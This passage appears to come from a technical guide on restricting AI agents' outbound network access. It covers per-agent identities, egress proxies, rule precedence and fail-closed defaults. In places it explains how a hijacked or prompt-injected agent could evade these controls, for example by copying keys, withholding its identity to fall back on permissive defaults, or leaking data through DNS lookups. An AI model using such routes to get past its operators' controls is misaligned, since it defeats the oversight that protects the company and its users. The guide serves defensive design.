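Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* describes Agent Gateway, a managed service in which each agent gets a SPIFFE-format identity and a certificate and must connect to the gateway over mutual TLS. For agents that Google hosts, the identifier is the agent's resource path on the hosting service. That path identifies a deployed agent, apparently not an individual run, so forty simultaneous runs would probably share an identity.

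One of mutual TLS's two weak points for agents is the private key, which SPIFFE delivers to the program unencrypted. If an attacker takes over the agent and copies the key, anyone who has the copy and can reach the proxy can impersonate run 4127 until the certificate expires. A separate program that holds the key and makes the connection for the agent would make the key harder to copy, but a compromised agent could still send requests through that program.

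The other weak point is mapping the certificate to a name. Smokescreen lets operators replace the function that identifies the client, and the replacement receives the whole HTTP request. Stripe's example reads a different field of the certificate, but an operator could write a function that reads a header instead. S(a) would then contain every identity again, even with mutual TLS enabled.

### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

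A token is a credential, often a signed statement, that an agent sends with a request. A token can name both the agent and the user, as OAuth's delegation tokens do, whereas a SPIFFE certificate carries exactly one SPIFFE name. A company whose policy depends on both Dana and the coding agent will therefore probably need a token, even if it already uses mutual TLS.

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) lists several incidents in which flaws elsewhere in the software exposed such tokens. Agents add more ways to leak a token, since any token the model can see may end up in a message, a log file or a tool call. If the invoice agent obtained the coding agent's token, S(a) would contain two identities and its reach would grow from 3 destinations to 6.

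DPoP prevents the use of a stolen token by tying it to a key pair. The client proves that it holds the private key when it asks for the token, and the authorization server binds the token to the matching public key. For every later request, the client signs a new proof. If the coding agent asked GitHub for a list of issues, the content of the proof might be:

```
{
  "jti": "run4127-8f3a91c6d2e7",
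  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://api.github.com/issues",
  "iat": 1791331200,
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
}
```

The signed proof contains a unique identifier, the request's method and address, the time, and a hash of the token. The server that receives the request checks the signature and compares each field with the actual request. It also checks that the signing key is the one bound to the token. An egress proxy could make the same checks if it received both the token and the proof.

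Someone who steals only the token cannot produce a proof. Someone who also steals a proof can use it only while it is recent, and only for requests with the same method and address. A server that records the identifiers of proofs it has seen can refuse these repeats too. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so it doesn't show what data the agent sent.

DPoP gives much less protection when the attacker controls the agent. Fett and colleagues discuss malicious code inside a browser application, which can use the signing key just as the application does. They leave this threat out of scope because there is probably no feasible defence at that layer. An agent following injected instructions presents the same problem, since its software will sign whatever requests it makes. Code with access to the key can also sign proofs dated in the future and send them elsewhere with the token.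 A server can block these advance proofs by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server recently supplied.

DPoP shows that whoever sent the token holds a certain key, but it does not authenticate the client. The agent's name still comes from the token, so the authorization server must verify the client's identity before issuing it. Google Cloud uses both mutual TLS and DPoP. The agent's mutual TLS connection ends at Agent Gateway, and Google requires DPoP to validate a token bound to the agent's certificate for access beyond the gateway.

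### The program that opened the connection

OpenShell also checks which program file opened each connection. According to an earlier version of NVIDIA's guidance, the proxy gets the running program's path from the kernel and traces the programs that started it. The first time a program connects, the proxy records a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents. If the file later changes, OpenShell refuses the connection. The current guidance adds that paths on a program's command line never authorise access. Whoever starts a program can write almost anything there, so accepting those paths would break the rule against relying on evidence the agent can choose.

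This check can separate traffic by program within a single sandbox, which a network path or a pod label cannot do. In the coding agent's sandbox, for example, the company could let Git reach github.com without allowing every other program to. But the check identifies programs, not agents. Runs 4127 and 4128 both use Git, and the invoice agent might too.

Interpreters weaken the program check further. A Python script runs inside the Python interpreter, so if the company lets that interpreter reach pypi.org, a script from a malicious package can reach it too. A rule in OpenShell can also match a program that started the caller. If the company lists the agent's launcher, everything the launcher starts gets the same access. The recorded hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since its first use. If an attacker replaced the file before then, OpenShell would record the replacement's hash. The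 program check is most useful as an extra restriction on top of an identity for the sandbox.

### Several agents in one process or sandbox

Suppose the company runs the invoice and support agents in one sandbox to save memory. They then share an address, network path and labels. Putting them in separate containers within one pod wouldn't help, because Cilium treats containers that share an address as one endpoint with one identity. The policy for that identity has to allow both agents' destinations, so each agent can reach 5 destinations instead of 3.

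Separate certificates don't necessarily solve this. SPIFFE allows one process to hold several identities and returns all of them together. An optional hint, such as "internal" or "external", suggests when to use each one, but the process chooses. If both agents run in that process and either can execute code there, S(a) contains both identities.

The most reliable solution is to give each agent its own sandbox, though this takes some memory and startup time. A separate sandbox is also the most reliable solution for a subagent whose parent has a broader allowlist.

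Agents can share a process safely only if trusted code assigns their identities and the agents cannot interfere with it. For example, the program that runs both agents could record which one asked for each tool call and attach that agent's token to the resulting request. This is reasonable for agents that can only choose from a fixed set of tools. But the coding agent runs scripts and third-party packages, which may be able to read both tokens if they run in the shared process.

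### Proxies that merge connections

A proxy that forwards traffic for many agents can make them indistinguishable to the network. The specification for SPIFFE's Broker Endpoint explains that early designs ran one proxy beside each workload, where it could collect that workload's identity, while later designs used one proxy per machine for all its workloads. Under the existing standard, SPIFFE would treat that shared proxy as the workload. If the proxy then connected to the enforcement point under its own identity, requests from all three of the company's agents would carry that identity, as they would with a shared service account.

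The easiest way to avoid this is to apply the per-agent rules at or before the point where the connections merge. Smokescreen does this by checking each client's certificate before it forwards anything. It is partly meant to hide which Stripe service made a request, so that financial partners see only a stable set of addresses. Hiding the service after the check doesn't weaken the policy, but a partner can't use its log of addresses to identify the service responsible.

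If the enforcement point comes after the merge, the merging proxy has to pass on each agent's identity. SPIFFE's Broker Endpoint, which is still at an early "incubating" stage, would let an authorised proxy obtain certificates on behalf of the workloads it serves. The proxy can specify a workload by its pod's unique identifier, but it still has to work out correctly which pod sent the traffic. Solo's proxy can instead forward the agent's signed identity token to the outside service, which can verify it directly.

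The merging proxy could also write the agent's name in a header. This is safe only if the proxy deletes any such header the agent supplied and the enforcement point accepts the header only from that proxy. The agent then cannot influence the name, but an attacker who compromised the proxy could impersonate every agent it serves. For the same reason, SPIFFE requires brokers to authenticate with mutual TLS and recommends a fixed policy on which ones may connect.

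A merging proxy also has to attach the identity to each request, not just to each connection, because proxies often reuse an open connection to save time. If the coding agent's request goes first and the invoice agent's follows on the same connection, an enforcement point that checked identity only when the connection opened would apply the coding agent's allowlist to both.

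## How is a single request allowed or denied?

Suppose run 4127 of the coding agent presents a valid certificate and asks the proxy for a connection to `GitHub.com.` on port 443. The agent's allowlist contains `github.com`. Before it can apply the list, the proxy has to treat both spellings as the same host. It also needs a fixed order for its rules, in case one permits the destination and another forbids it. A default-deny proxy can decide in seven steps:

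1. Establish the agent's identity, and the user's if the request is delegated.
2. Normalise the destination, so that every spelling of a host takes one standard form.
3. Find the rules for that identity.
4. If an explicit denial matches, refuse.
5. Otherwise, if a permission matches, allow.
6. Otherwise, refuse.
7. Record the decision.

The proxy allows a request only if at least one of the identity's rules permits the destination and none denies it. If no destinations are denied, run 4127 can connect to github.com, but the invoice agent can't because none of its rules permits github.com.

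Normalising hostnames matters because DNS ignores capitalisation and a final dot, while a plain text comparison does not. Names with accented letters also have both a readable form and an ASCII encoding called Punycode. Stripe requires Punycode in Smokescreen's hostname rules "to prevent ambiguity". If an unusual spelling fails to match a permission, the proxy refuses a request it should have allowed, and if it fails to match a denial, the request may get through under a broader permission.

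### Checks before and after the name lookup

The proxy should decide whether to allow a request before it looks up the destination's address or connects to it. A lookup is also egress, because the query can reach a server controlled by the domain's owner, so a program allowed to look up any name can send information out in the name. An attempted connection can also reveal which machines on an internal network respond.

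Permit's *Security*, a documentation page from a software company, describes an egress proxy for AI agents that makes no DNS lookup and opens no connection to the target until a rule authorises the request. The proxy counts requests that match a rule against two budgets for each agent, which default to 600 requests a minute to one host and 1,200 a minute to one registered domain, such as example.com and everything under it. If the counter is unavailable, the proxy lets requests through uncounted, so Permit advises against treating the budgets as a security boundary.

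Whoever controls a permitted domain's DNS records can point the name at an internal address. The proxy, which is inside the company's network, might then connect to a machine that the attacker can't reach directly. This attack is called server-side request forgery. The cloud metadata endpoint is a particularly sensitive target because it provides credentials.

An allowed request therefore needs another check between the lookup and the connection. Before any lookup, Permit's proxy rejects names with endings such as `.internal` and internal addresses written directly in the request, even in obscure numeric formats. After the lookup, it rejects the connection if any returned address is internal. Otherwise, it connects to one of the checked addresses without looking up the name again, because a second lookup could return a different address. Smokescreen also resolves each name and checks that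 the address is public. Stripe added this check partly to stop people from using its webhooks, which send notifications to outside addresses, to scan its internal network.

Some companies need exceptions for private addresses. The invented company's finance API might have one, for example. Smokescreen lets operators allow specific addresses or ranges. Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to VPC network* describes a setting that sends traffic for private addresses into the customer's private network. When that setting is on, the rules also have to restrict access to internal systems.

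### What the enforcement point can read

The precision of a rule depends on how much of the traffic the enforcement point can read.

| Readable information | Example of a rule | What the rule cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and port | The coding agent may reach 192.0.2.10 on port 443 | Sites that share the address |
| DNS name in a lookup | The coding agent may look up github.com and connect to the addresses returned | Sites that share those addresses |
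| Hostname in a CONNECT request | The coding agent may open a tunnel to github.com | Requests inside the tunnel |
| Hostname in the TLS handshake | The coding agent may start an encrypted connection to github.com | Requests inside the connection |
| Full request after decryption | The invoice agent may read statements at the finance API but not delete them | Safe and harmful content in requests of the same form |

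Ordinary Kubernetes policy can use only the first row. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* (version 1.36) lists pod, namespace and IP address block as the three ways a rule can select the other end of a connection. The packets that open a connection carry addresses but not the name the program looked up. A rule for github.com therefore needs something to translate the name into addresses and keep them current, which the standard resource doesn't include. Narasimha considers address-based policy insufficient for agents because they reach outside services by name and the addresses change.

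Cilium translates permitted domain names into IP addresses by passing DNS queries through its own proxy and reading the answers, as its *Layer 3 Policies* explains. When an answer gives the addresses of a permitted name, Cilium adds those addresses to the rules for the pods that the policy covers.

### The two-sandbox demonstration

Agent Sandbox's demonstration with the team-a and team-b sandboxes relies on this translation. Step by step, it runs as follows:

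1. A DNS policy selects both sandboxes. Once any egress rule selects a pod, Cilium blocks all outbound connections that no rule permits, so both sandboxes can now make DNS queries and nothing else. The policy also sends those queries through Cilium's DNS proxy.
2. Another policy permits team-a to reach github.com on port 443.
3. Team-a runs `git clone` to copy a small repository. Its lookup gives Cilium the current addresses for github.com, and the copy succeeds.
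4. Team-b runs the same command. Its lookup succeeds too, but no rule permits the connection. Cilium drops the packets, and the command times out.
5. The operator adds a policy permitting team-b to reach github.com. The same command now succeeds, although nothing inside the sandbox has changed.

Without the DNS policy, even team-a's copy fails, because Cilium has no addresses to permit. Agent Sandbox supplies a script to check that requests fail and succeed as expected. This is good evidence that access follows the label, but neither sandbox contains an agent trying to get around the policy.

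Team-b could look up github.com before it had permission to connect. Google's built-in domain rules for Kubernetes also leave lookups open. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* describes a pod that may connect only to www.github.com but can look up any domain. Information can leave through those lookups, so a company worried about data theft needs separate rules for DNS. Cilium can enforce such rules, and in an example from its *Standalone DNS Proxy (alpha)*, a pod can look up cilium.io but gets the answer REFUSED for example.com.

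A domain rule that works through IP addresses also permits every other site at the same address. Google Cloud's services share a range of addresses, so a rule permitting compute.googleapis.com also permits Google Cloud's other APIs, possibly dozens of them.

Kubernetes' *NPEP-133* proposes supporting domain names in ClusterNetworkPolicy, a newer resource that Seetharaman (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, introduced in June. The proposal allows domain names only in rules that permit traffic, because a network plugin may not know every address behind a name. If an address is missing, an allow rule fails to admit some legitimate traffic, but a deny rule lets some forbidden traffic through, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults. The proposal also requires plugins that read DNS answers to trust only the cluster's designated DNS server, since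 an attacker who forged an answer could otherwise open a path to any address.

Wildcards can also cause errors when a company moves rules between products. Under the Kubernetes proposal, `*.example.com` covers both api.example.com and eu.api.example.com. In Google's and Cilium's domain rules, it covers only the first, and Cilium uses `**.example.com` for deeper levels. None of these patterns covers example.com itself. A company that copies a pattern unchanged from Cilium into a product that follows the proposal could therefore allow more domains than before.

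### Hostnames in a proxy connection

A proxy can get the hostname from the program. The program sends `CONNECT github.com:443` to ask for a tunnel, then starts TLS inside it. The first message of the TLS handshake usually includes the hostname again, unencrypted, in a field called server name indication (SNI). A proxy that uses either name can distinguish github.com from another site at the same IP address, provided that the program sends the true hostname.

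agentgateway's *Egress proxy*, the documentation for an open-source gateway, describes a mode for each name. Route mode compares the CONNECT hostname with the allowlist and answers a forbidden request with a 404 error. Tunnel mode accepts the CONNECT request first and then checks the SNI hostname, so a refusal looks like a broken TLS connection. An agent may handle the two failures differently. It could stop after a clear refusal, but it might keep retrying what looks like a network fault.

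Only route mode can authenticate the client. In tunnel mode, a per-agent policy would need another source for the agent's identity, such as a dedicated network path.

The program chooses both the CONNECT hostname and the hostname in the SNI field, so the proxy should connect only to the host it has checked. Tunnel mode does this by sending the connection to the SNI hostname. A proxy that checks only the CONNECT hostname may miss a handshake for a different site on the same server.

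### What decryption costs

A hostname rule can't let the invoice agent read financial statements while preventing it from deleting them, because both requests go to the same host. To tell them apart, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. The agent's TLS connection ends at the proxy, which opens another one to the destination. agentgateway can do this by issuing a certificate for each requested hostname, signed by a certificate authority that the operator supplies. The agent's programs have to trust that authority, or they will reject the connection.

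This requires a lot of trust in the proxy. Anyone who steals the authority's private key can impersonate any website to every program that trusts the authority. The programs also no longer check the destination's real certificate, so they depend on the proxy to check it properly. If a destination requires mutual TLS, the agent's certificate no longer reaches it, and the proxy needs another way to authenticate.

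The proxy creates a privacy risk because it can read everything the agent sends and receives, which could include customer records, private messages, source code and Dana's access token. An administrator could see material that Dana intended only for GitHub, and misconfigured logging could keep a copy of it. A compromised proxy would expose the traffic of every agent that uses it.

Besides allowing precise rules, decryption lets Permit's proxy add a secret to a request so that the agent never holds it, which is called credential injection. The proxy also tries to remove the secret from the response in case the destination repeats it, but it looks for exact bytes and can miss a secret returned in a different encoding. Permit warns that its gateway stores these credentials unencrypted by default. Unless the operator changes that setting, credential injection moves the secrets from the agents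 to one poorly protected store.

Both products let operators choose which hosts' traffic to decrypt. The invented company could decrypt requests to the finance API, where reading and deleting need different rules, and leave package downloads from files.pythonhosted.org encrypted. Decryption alone doesn't restrict where agents can connect. agentgateway's example configuration for inspecting all HTTPS traffic contains no allowlist and, according to a warning in the documentation, permits every HTTPS destination.

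### Google's rules on hosts, paths, methods and tools

Google Cloud's Access policies, which apply to traffic through its Agent Gateway, use much of this extra detail. Each rule allows or denies access for named agents when a condition is true. The available conditions depend on whether the destination is in Agent Registry, a catalogue of agents, tool servers and endpoints. According to Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies*, a rule can test the host, path and HTTP method of an unregistered destination. For a registered tool server, it can test the tool's name and whether the tool is marked read-only or destructive.

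According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the gateway allows access only to explicitly authorised resources by default. It also blocks unregistered tool servers, agents and tools unless the operator chooses otherwise.

Suppose the invoice agent has these two rules. The allow condition comes from Google's documentation, and the denial is invented:

```
allow: destination.unregistered.host == 'finance.example.com' &&
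       destination.unregistered.path.startsWith('/v1/statements')

deny:  destination.unregistered.method == 'delete'
```

Denials override permissions, so the gateway would decide as follows:

| Request to finance.example.com | Allow rule matches | Deny rule matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET /v1/statements/september | yes | no | allow |
| DELETE /v1/statements/september | yes | yes | refuse |
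| POST /v1/statements/september | yes | no | allow |
| GET /v1/payments | no | no | refuse |

The allow rule doesn't restrict the method, so it permits the POST request, which might change a statement. Limiting the rule to `get` would fix this and make the denial unnecessary. The path test also accepts `/v1/statements-archive`, which begins with the same text. A host test that accepts any name ending in `example.com` would accept `notexample.com`, which may belong to someone else.

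Conditions on tools have a different weakness. The read-only and destructive markings are hints that usually come from the tool server's own description of its tools, so a malicious server could mark a destructive tool as harmless. Google recommends naming specific tools instead of using wildcards. This avoids relying on the hints, but a server can still change what a named tool does.

### How precedence changes the result

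Smokescreen resolves conflicts differently. According to its package documentation on pkg.go.dev, it first checks the domains allowed for the client's role (its term for the client's identity), then a global denylist, then a global allowlist. If none of them matches, the role's policy applies. "Enforce" refuses the request, "open" allows it, and "report", an observe-only mode, allows it with a warning.

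Suppose that after an incident involving GitHub, the security team adds github.com to a denylist that covers every agent. A new trial agent runs under the open policy and has no list of its own.

| Agent requesting github.com | Before the denial | After, if denials override | After, in Smokescreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent (github.com on its own list) | allow | refuse | allow |
| Support agent (github.com not on its list) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
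| Trial agent (open policy, no list) | allow | refuse | refuse |

In Smokescreen, the denial stops the trial agent but not the coding agent, which is the one that uses GitHub for its work. The general difference is easy to write down. Let A be a role's own allowlist, G the global allowlist and D the global denylist. For a role under the enforce policy, the permitted destinations are

(A ∪ G) \ D if denials override, and

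A ∪ (G \ D) in Smokescreen,

where the backslash means "except those in". The two sets differ by exactly A ∩ D, the destinations that the role's list permits and the company denies. For an enforced role, Smokescreen's denylist can only cancel entries on the global allowlist.

Smokescreen's order makes exceptions easy. If the company blocks file-sharing sites for everyone and one agent needs one of them, an administrator adds the site to that agent's list. But the same order makes the global denylist a poor emergency control and prevents it from serving as the organisation's ceiling in the intersection rule. To block GitHub for every agent, the security team would have to remove github.com from each role's list or block GitHub's addresses through Smokescreen's separate address settings. Letting denials override allowlists seems the better default for autonomous agents, because a security team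 responding to an incident may not know every list that includes the destination.

The trial agent can also get around the denylist. Smokescreen applies hostname rules to the name in the request, so a role under the open policy can still reach a denied site by using its IP address. Stripe therefore recommends allowlists wherever possible.

Cilium's deny rules override its allow rules, as Google's do. Ordinary Kubernetes policy has no deny rules, and a pod may make any connection that at least one applicable policy allows. Google's domain rules for Kubernetes combine with ordinary policies in the same way, so a list of allowed domains restricts very little if an old policy that allows a wide range of addresses is still in place.

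### Rules that cannot be evaluated

A rule may refer to something missing from the request. agentgateway's *HTTP authorization* gives the example of a rule that checks a token's intended recipient when the request has no token. agentgateway treats a condition it can't evaluate as false. A denial written as "refuse if the token is not for my-service" therefore doesn't match a request without a token, and the denial fails open, meaning that another rule may allow the request because the check didn't work.

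agentgateway offers "require" rules for such cases. It applies denials first, then requirements, then permissions, and refuses the request if any requirement is false or can't be evaluated. A rule written as "require that the token is for my-service" would refuse the request without a token. The gateway's authorization is also not default-deny unless the operator writes at least one allow rule. With no rules it allows everything, and with only denials and requirements it allows whatever they don't block.

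SecureAuth documents a gateway that reads its rules from top to bottom, applies the first match and refuses a tool call that matches nothing. The gateway skips rules with invalid conditions, which SecureAuth describes as failing closed. That is true for an invalid allow rule, but skipping an invalid deny rule would let a call through if a valid allow rule for the same tool came later.

### Connections that outlast the decision

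A connection can stay open after the rule that permitted it has changed. Google's domain rules for Kubernetes leave existing connections active when an operator deletes a policy. For ordinary Kubernetes policies, the network plugin determines whether a change affects open connections.

For each new request it can read, Permit's proxy checks whether the agent's access has been revoked. It can't read requests inside an encrypted tunnel, so that traffic continues after revocation until the client closes the tunnel or the tunnel is idle for too long. If the proxy decrypts the traffic, revocation takes effect at the next request, but rule changes still apply only to new connections. If the company removes github.com from the coding agent's list during an incident, it should also close the agent's open connections.

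## What should happen to a request with no identity?

A request is unattributed if the enforcement point has no verified identity for it, and an unattributed request matches no agent's allowlist. When the enforcement point can't check identity or policy, it can either refuse the request, which is called failing closed, or permit it, which is called failing open. Failing closed is the right default for autonomous agents, but the best way to refuse depends on what went wrong.

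| State | Example at the invented company | Safe result |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | A subagent connects without a certificate | Refuse, and ask for a credential |
| Invalid credential | The certificate for run 4127 has expired | Refuse, and apply no default list |
| Valid identity, no policy | A new marketing agent has a certificate, but nobody has written its allowlist | Refuse every destination |
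| Identity not yet propagated | Run 4128 has started, but its registration hasn't reached the machine it runs on | Refuse for now, and tell the client to retry |
| Policy service unreachable | The proxy recognises the coding agent but can't look up its rules | Refuse, unless a recent decision covers the same identity and destination |

The proxy can still identify the agent when a policy is missing or the policy service is down, so it can log those refusals under the agent's name. In the other states, it can't attribute the request to an agent.

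The proxy should also return HTTP 407 for missing or invalid proxy credentials, 403 for a forbidden request and 503 for a temporary fault, so the agent can tell whether retrying makes sense.

If the network leaves unknown workloads unrestricted, a new sandbox may be able to reach anything until its policy propagates. The launching system should therefore start the agent only after the identity and its rules both work.

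SecureOps, a proxy for agent traffic, follows most of the table. Its documentation calls failing closed "the contract" and lists an error, a timeout, an unreachable policy service and an unknown destination as reasons to refuse a request. Permit handles a valid identity with no policy. According to its *Authorization & Trust*, the proxy first refuses any request that matches no rule. For the rest, it asks the policy service whether the agent holds a role that authorises the rule, so it refuses every request from an agent with no role. An outage of the policy service shouldn't affect the first check, which doesn't use it.

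### Permissive fallbacks in real products

Kubernetes fails open by default, allowing a pod all outbound connections until an egress policy selects it. In Agent Sandbox's demonstration, the baseline policy selects pods labelled team-a or team-b. Neither that policy nor the GitHub rules would select a third pod with a missing or misspelled label. A pod with no recognised identity would therefore have the widest access in the demonstration.

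The remedy is a network policy that selects every pod and permits nothing. The operator leaves the policy's pod selector empty, which makes it match every pod in the namespace. The operator also sets the policy type to `Egress` but writes no egress rules, so those pods have no permitted destinations. Other policies can then add destinations for pods with particular labels. The default-deny policy covers only its own namespace, so each new namespace needs a copy. Kubernetes stores the policy even if the cluster's network plugin doesn't enforce it, so its presence in the cluster doesn't prove that traffic is blocked.

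In route mode, agentgateway can require a username and password, but its basic authentication defaults to "optional". This setting rejects requests with wrong credentials but admits requests with none. If the setting is "strict", the proxy answers a request without credentials with a 407 error.

An operator can also configure strict authentication where it has no effect. Policies attached to the listener in tunnel mode do not apply to the CONNECT request, so clients could open tunnels without a password even if the configuration file requires one.

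Smokescreen, which calls an identity a role, has a setting named `allow_missing_role` for clients without one. pkg.go.dev lists this setting and a separate error for a missing role. When the setting is on, Smokescreen applies its default rule to clients without a role. According to pkg.go.dev, it applies the same default to a client whose role has no rule of its own. The safety of both cases therefore depends on how an administrator wrote the default rule.

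An example from the hosting company Fly.io runs Stripe's proxy with a password and a safe default. The default rule uses the "enforce" action and lists no domains, so it blocks every client that lacks the password. The proxy also exits at startup if nobody has set a password. But every client with the password gets the observe-only "report" action, so the proxy doesn't distinguish between the clients it admits.

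An empty default rule in Smokescreen may still allow some traffic, because the global allowlist also applies to enforced roles. If the company had put the model endpoint and github.com on that list, a client with no role could reach both.

According to Stripe's README, an operator can help guard against a careless default by disabling the "open" action, which makes any configuration that uses it fail validation. The README also shows how easily developers neglect the missing-identity case. It includes a fictional example of code that reads the role from a certificate. If the certificate lacks the relevant field, the code creates an error but never returns it. It then reads the first item of an empty list, which causes a crash in Go, the language Smokescreen uses. The crash may stop the request, but an operator who copied the code would not get the orderly refusal its author seems to have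 intended.

Hermes, an agent program from Nous Research, can be configured to fail open when its egress proxy is down. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes an optional proxy, off by default, that gives the agent's Docker sandbox placeholder tokens and swaps in the real keys as requests leave. If an operator enables the proxy and it isn't running, Hermes refuses to start the sandbox, because `enforce_on_docker` is true by default. If the operator sets it to false, Hermes logs a warning and starts the sandbox with the real keys inside and a direct outbound connection that bypasses the destination allowlist.

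Hermes has another fallback, for missing keys. An operator can set the proxy to fetch real keys from Bitwarden, a service that stores secrets, each time it starts. Nous Research's *Egress proxy internals* shows that if any key is missing, the proxy won't start unless `allow_env_fallback` is true. With the fallback on, the proxy may start with an old key from the host. This can undo a key rotation without anyone noticing, though it doesn't make a request anonymous.

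Products that control incoming traffic have similar defaults for callers that match no rule. In Tetrate's *Security Setting*, the rules mode accepts all requests if the operator provides no authorization rules. A Barracuda product that filters requests by client certificate allows a request whose certificate matches none of its rules.

Permissive fallbacks can be useful for migrations or testing, as Nous Research says of its own. An optional password lets an operator add authentication before every client has credentials. But such a setting can easily outlast the migration, because everything keeps working.

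### A subagent without an identity

Suppose the coding agent starts a subagent to install packages, but the launching system fails to give it a certificate. With an identity, the subagent could reach only the model endpoint, pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org. Its access now depends on the fallback policy.

| Treatment of unattributed requests | Destinations reached | Outside the installer's own list | Can it install a package? |
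|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | No |
| Minimal default list (model endpoint only) | 1 | 0 | No |
| Permissive default (all company destinations) | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| No policy selects it | Any address it can find | No fixed limit | Yes |

The last column shows why permissive fallbacks stay in place. If the request is refused, the installation fails, somebody investigates, and the company finds the missing certificate. The permissive default lets the installation succeed, but it also lets a program that runs third-party code reach the finance API and the mail service. Because nothing fails, nobody has a reason to check the log, which wouldn't identify the installer anyway.

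A permissive fallback also gives an agent more access when it withholds its identity. Suppose an attacker takes over the invoice agent, which may reach three destinations under its own name. If unattributed requests may go to all eight destinations, the attacker can reach the other five just by not sending the certificate, without stealing a key or forging a name. The coding agent would gain four destinations in the same way and the support agent five, which restores the 24 agent–destination pairs of the single shared allowlist.

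Let Dₐ be agent a's allowlist and D₀ the destinations open to unattributed requests. If the agent can withhold its credential, it can reach

Dₐ ∪ D₀,

and withholding it gains the agent the destinations in D₀ \ Dₐ. No agent gains anything if D₀ contains only destinations that every agent may already reach:

D₀ ⊆ D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ Dₙ.

The allowlists for the company's three agents have only the model endpoint in common. If the default list included anything else, at least one agent could gain access by losing its identity. Even with only the model endpoint allowed, an unidentified program could send data out in its prompts, and the company couldn't tell which agent had done it. Refusing requests with no identity is better unless something specific needs the exception.

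Counting destinations also understates the problem, because limits tied to an identity, such as a ban on one agent or a request budget, stop working if the agent can keep sending requests without that identity. An administrator who revokes run 4127's certificate expects the run to lose access, but under a permissive fallback the run might end up with more access than before.

Agents can also withhold part of an identity. When the coding agent works for Dana, the intersection rule limits it to the model endpoint and github.com. If it could present only its own identity, it would regain access to pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org. The enforcement point can't refuse every request that lacks a user's identity, because no particular person requests the nightly invoice run. The launching system should therefore keep a record, which the agent can't alter, of which person, if any, each run acts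 for. If that record names Dana, the enforcement point should refuse a request that lacks her identity, unless the request is for the agent's own operation.

How easily an agent can send a request without an identity depends on the attribution method. The agent can leave out a header, token or certificate, but it can't detach itself from a dedicated network path. It usually can't remove its own pod label either, though an agent with permission to start pods might start one without a label.

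### The objection that failing closed causes outages

Failing closed does interrupt work. If all three agents depend on one policy service and it goes down, all three stop, perhaps including one that was helping to repair the fault. Even a correct move to default deny can block traffic that nobody knew was necessary. Tigera's *Policy troubleshooting* describes a typical case, in which an operator permits web traffic but forgets the DNS lookups it depends on, so the web traffic fails. The operator then permits DNS on port 53, but the lookups still fail on some systems because the DNS server listens on port 5353.

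These are good reasons to make the checks more reliable but weak reasons to skip them, since an attacker may be able to cause the fault that lets requests through unchecked. A company can avoid most interruptions without allowing requests that have no identity.

The enforcement point can reuse recent decisions for a limited time. Suppose the proxy refreshes each permission every two minutes and discards it ten minutes after the last successful check. It confirms at 14:04 that the coding agent may reach github.com, and the policy service fails at 14:05. The agent can still reach github.com until 14:14. If it requests a new destination at 14:06, the proxy refuses.

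The drawback is slower revocation during an outage. If the security team removes github.com from the list at 14:07, the proxy can't fetch the change and may allow requests for another seven minutes. With a refresh interval r and an expiry time L, a cached permission expires between L − r and L after an outage begins. A removal takes effect within r when the service is working, but may take nearly L when it isn't. A company should therefore set L according to how long it could tolerate a withdrawn permission staying in effect.

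Each cached decision should be specific to one agent, one user (if there is one) and one destination. Otherwise, Omar's permission might let the agent install packages for Dana. The proxy must also keep verifying identities during the outage, which it can do with certificates if it holds the authority's public keys locally. Smokescreen can avoid a separate policy service by loading its rules from a file, but the company must then keep that file current on every proxy.

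Refusing every unattributed request would stop an agent that gets its credential over the network from ever getting one, because it has to reach the issuer before it has an identity. A narrow startup exception could let a new sandbox look up only the issuer's name and contact only the issuer, for perhaps a minute. SPIRE, the SPIFFE software described earlier, avoids this exception for the agent by delivering certificates through a local socket.

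The company can have an emergency override for cases the cache and bootstrap rules don't cover. Suppose Priya, the administrator on duty, needs the support agent to reach the mail service during a long outage. She logs in under her own name, gives a reason and permits that agent to use that destination for one hour. The enforcement point still verifies the agent's identity, and the log shows that Priya allowed the connection. The override must not depend on the failed policy service, so the enforcement point needs another way to check Priya's credentials. A switch that turns off all checks would be simpler, but it would also let every unidentified program connect.

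SAP Emarsys, which makes marketing software, has a similar procedure for workloads that can't use its normal list of permitted addresses. A team files a ticket that identifies the workload and explains why it needs an exception. If the infrastructure team agrees, it moves the workload to a group of machines that bypass the list. The ticket records who asked and why, but bypassing the list lets the workload reach much more than the single destination Priya permitted.

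With those exceptions in place, the default rule set can be empty. For Smokescreen, this means a default with the "enforce" action, no allowed domains and nothing on the global allowlist. Operators should check what "empty" means in each product, because an empty allowlist normally blocks every request but an empty denylist blocks none. In Hermes, leaving the list of forbidden address ranges unset keeps the built-in protection for internal networks, while setting it to an empty list removes that protection.

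### Traffic exempt by design

Some outbound traffic never reaches the per-agent check. For example, before a pod starts, its node (the machine it will run on) downloads the container image. Agent Sandbox notes that these downloads happen outside the pod's egress policy, so they work even under default deny. This is usually harmless, but an agent that can start pods and choose their images can make a node contact a registry that the agent can't reach. The company should separately restrict which registries the nodes can reach.

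Proxy settings create another group of exemptions. Many programs read the NO_PROXY variable, which lists names and addresses to contact without going through the proxy. SAP Emarsys tells its teams to list the cloud metadata server, services inside the cluster and every name under googleapis.com. Google API calls can fail without these entries. Other network controls may still apply to this traffic, but the proxy can't apply an allowlist to requests it never receives. For an agent, exempting the metadata server and everything under googleapis.com would leave a serious gap, so the company would need a separate rule for each.

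Hermes also exempts some traffic. Model calls from the main Hermes program on the host go directly to the provider with the real keys, because the proxy protects only the sandbox. Some Amazon and Google credentials don't work with the proxy's token replacement, so the real ones remain in the sandbox. The proxy currently covers only Docker sandboxes, and even there it can't intercept traffic from a program that ignores the proxy settings. An operator who needs reliable enforcement must also block direct connections at the network level.

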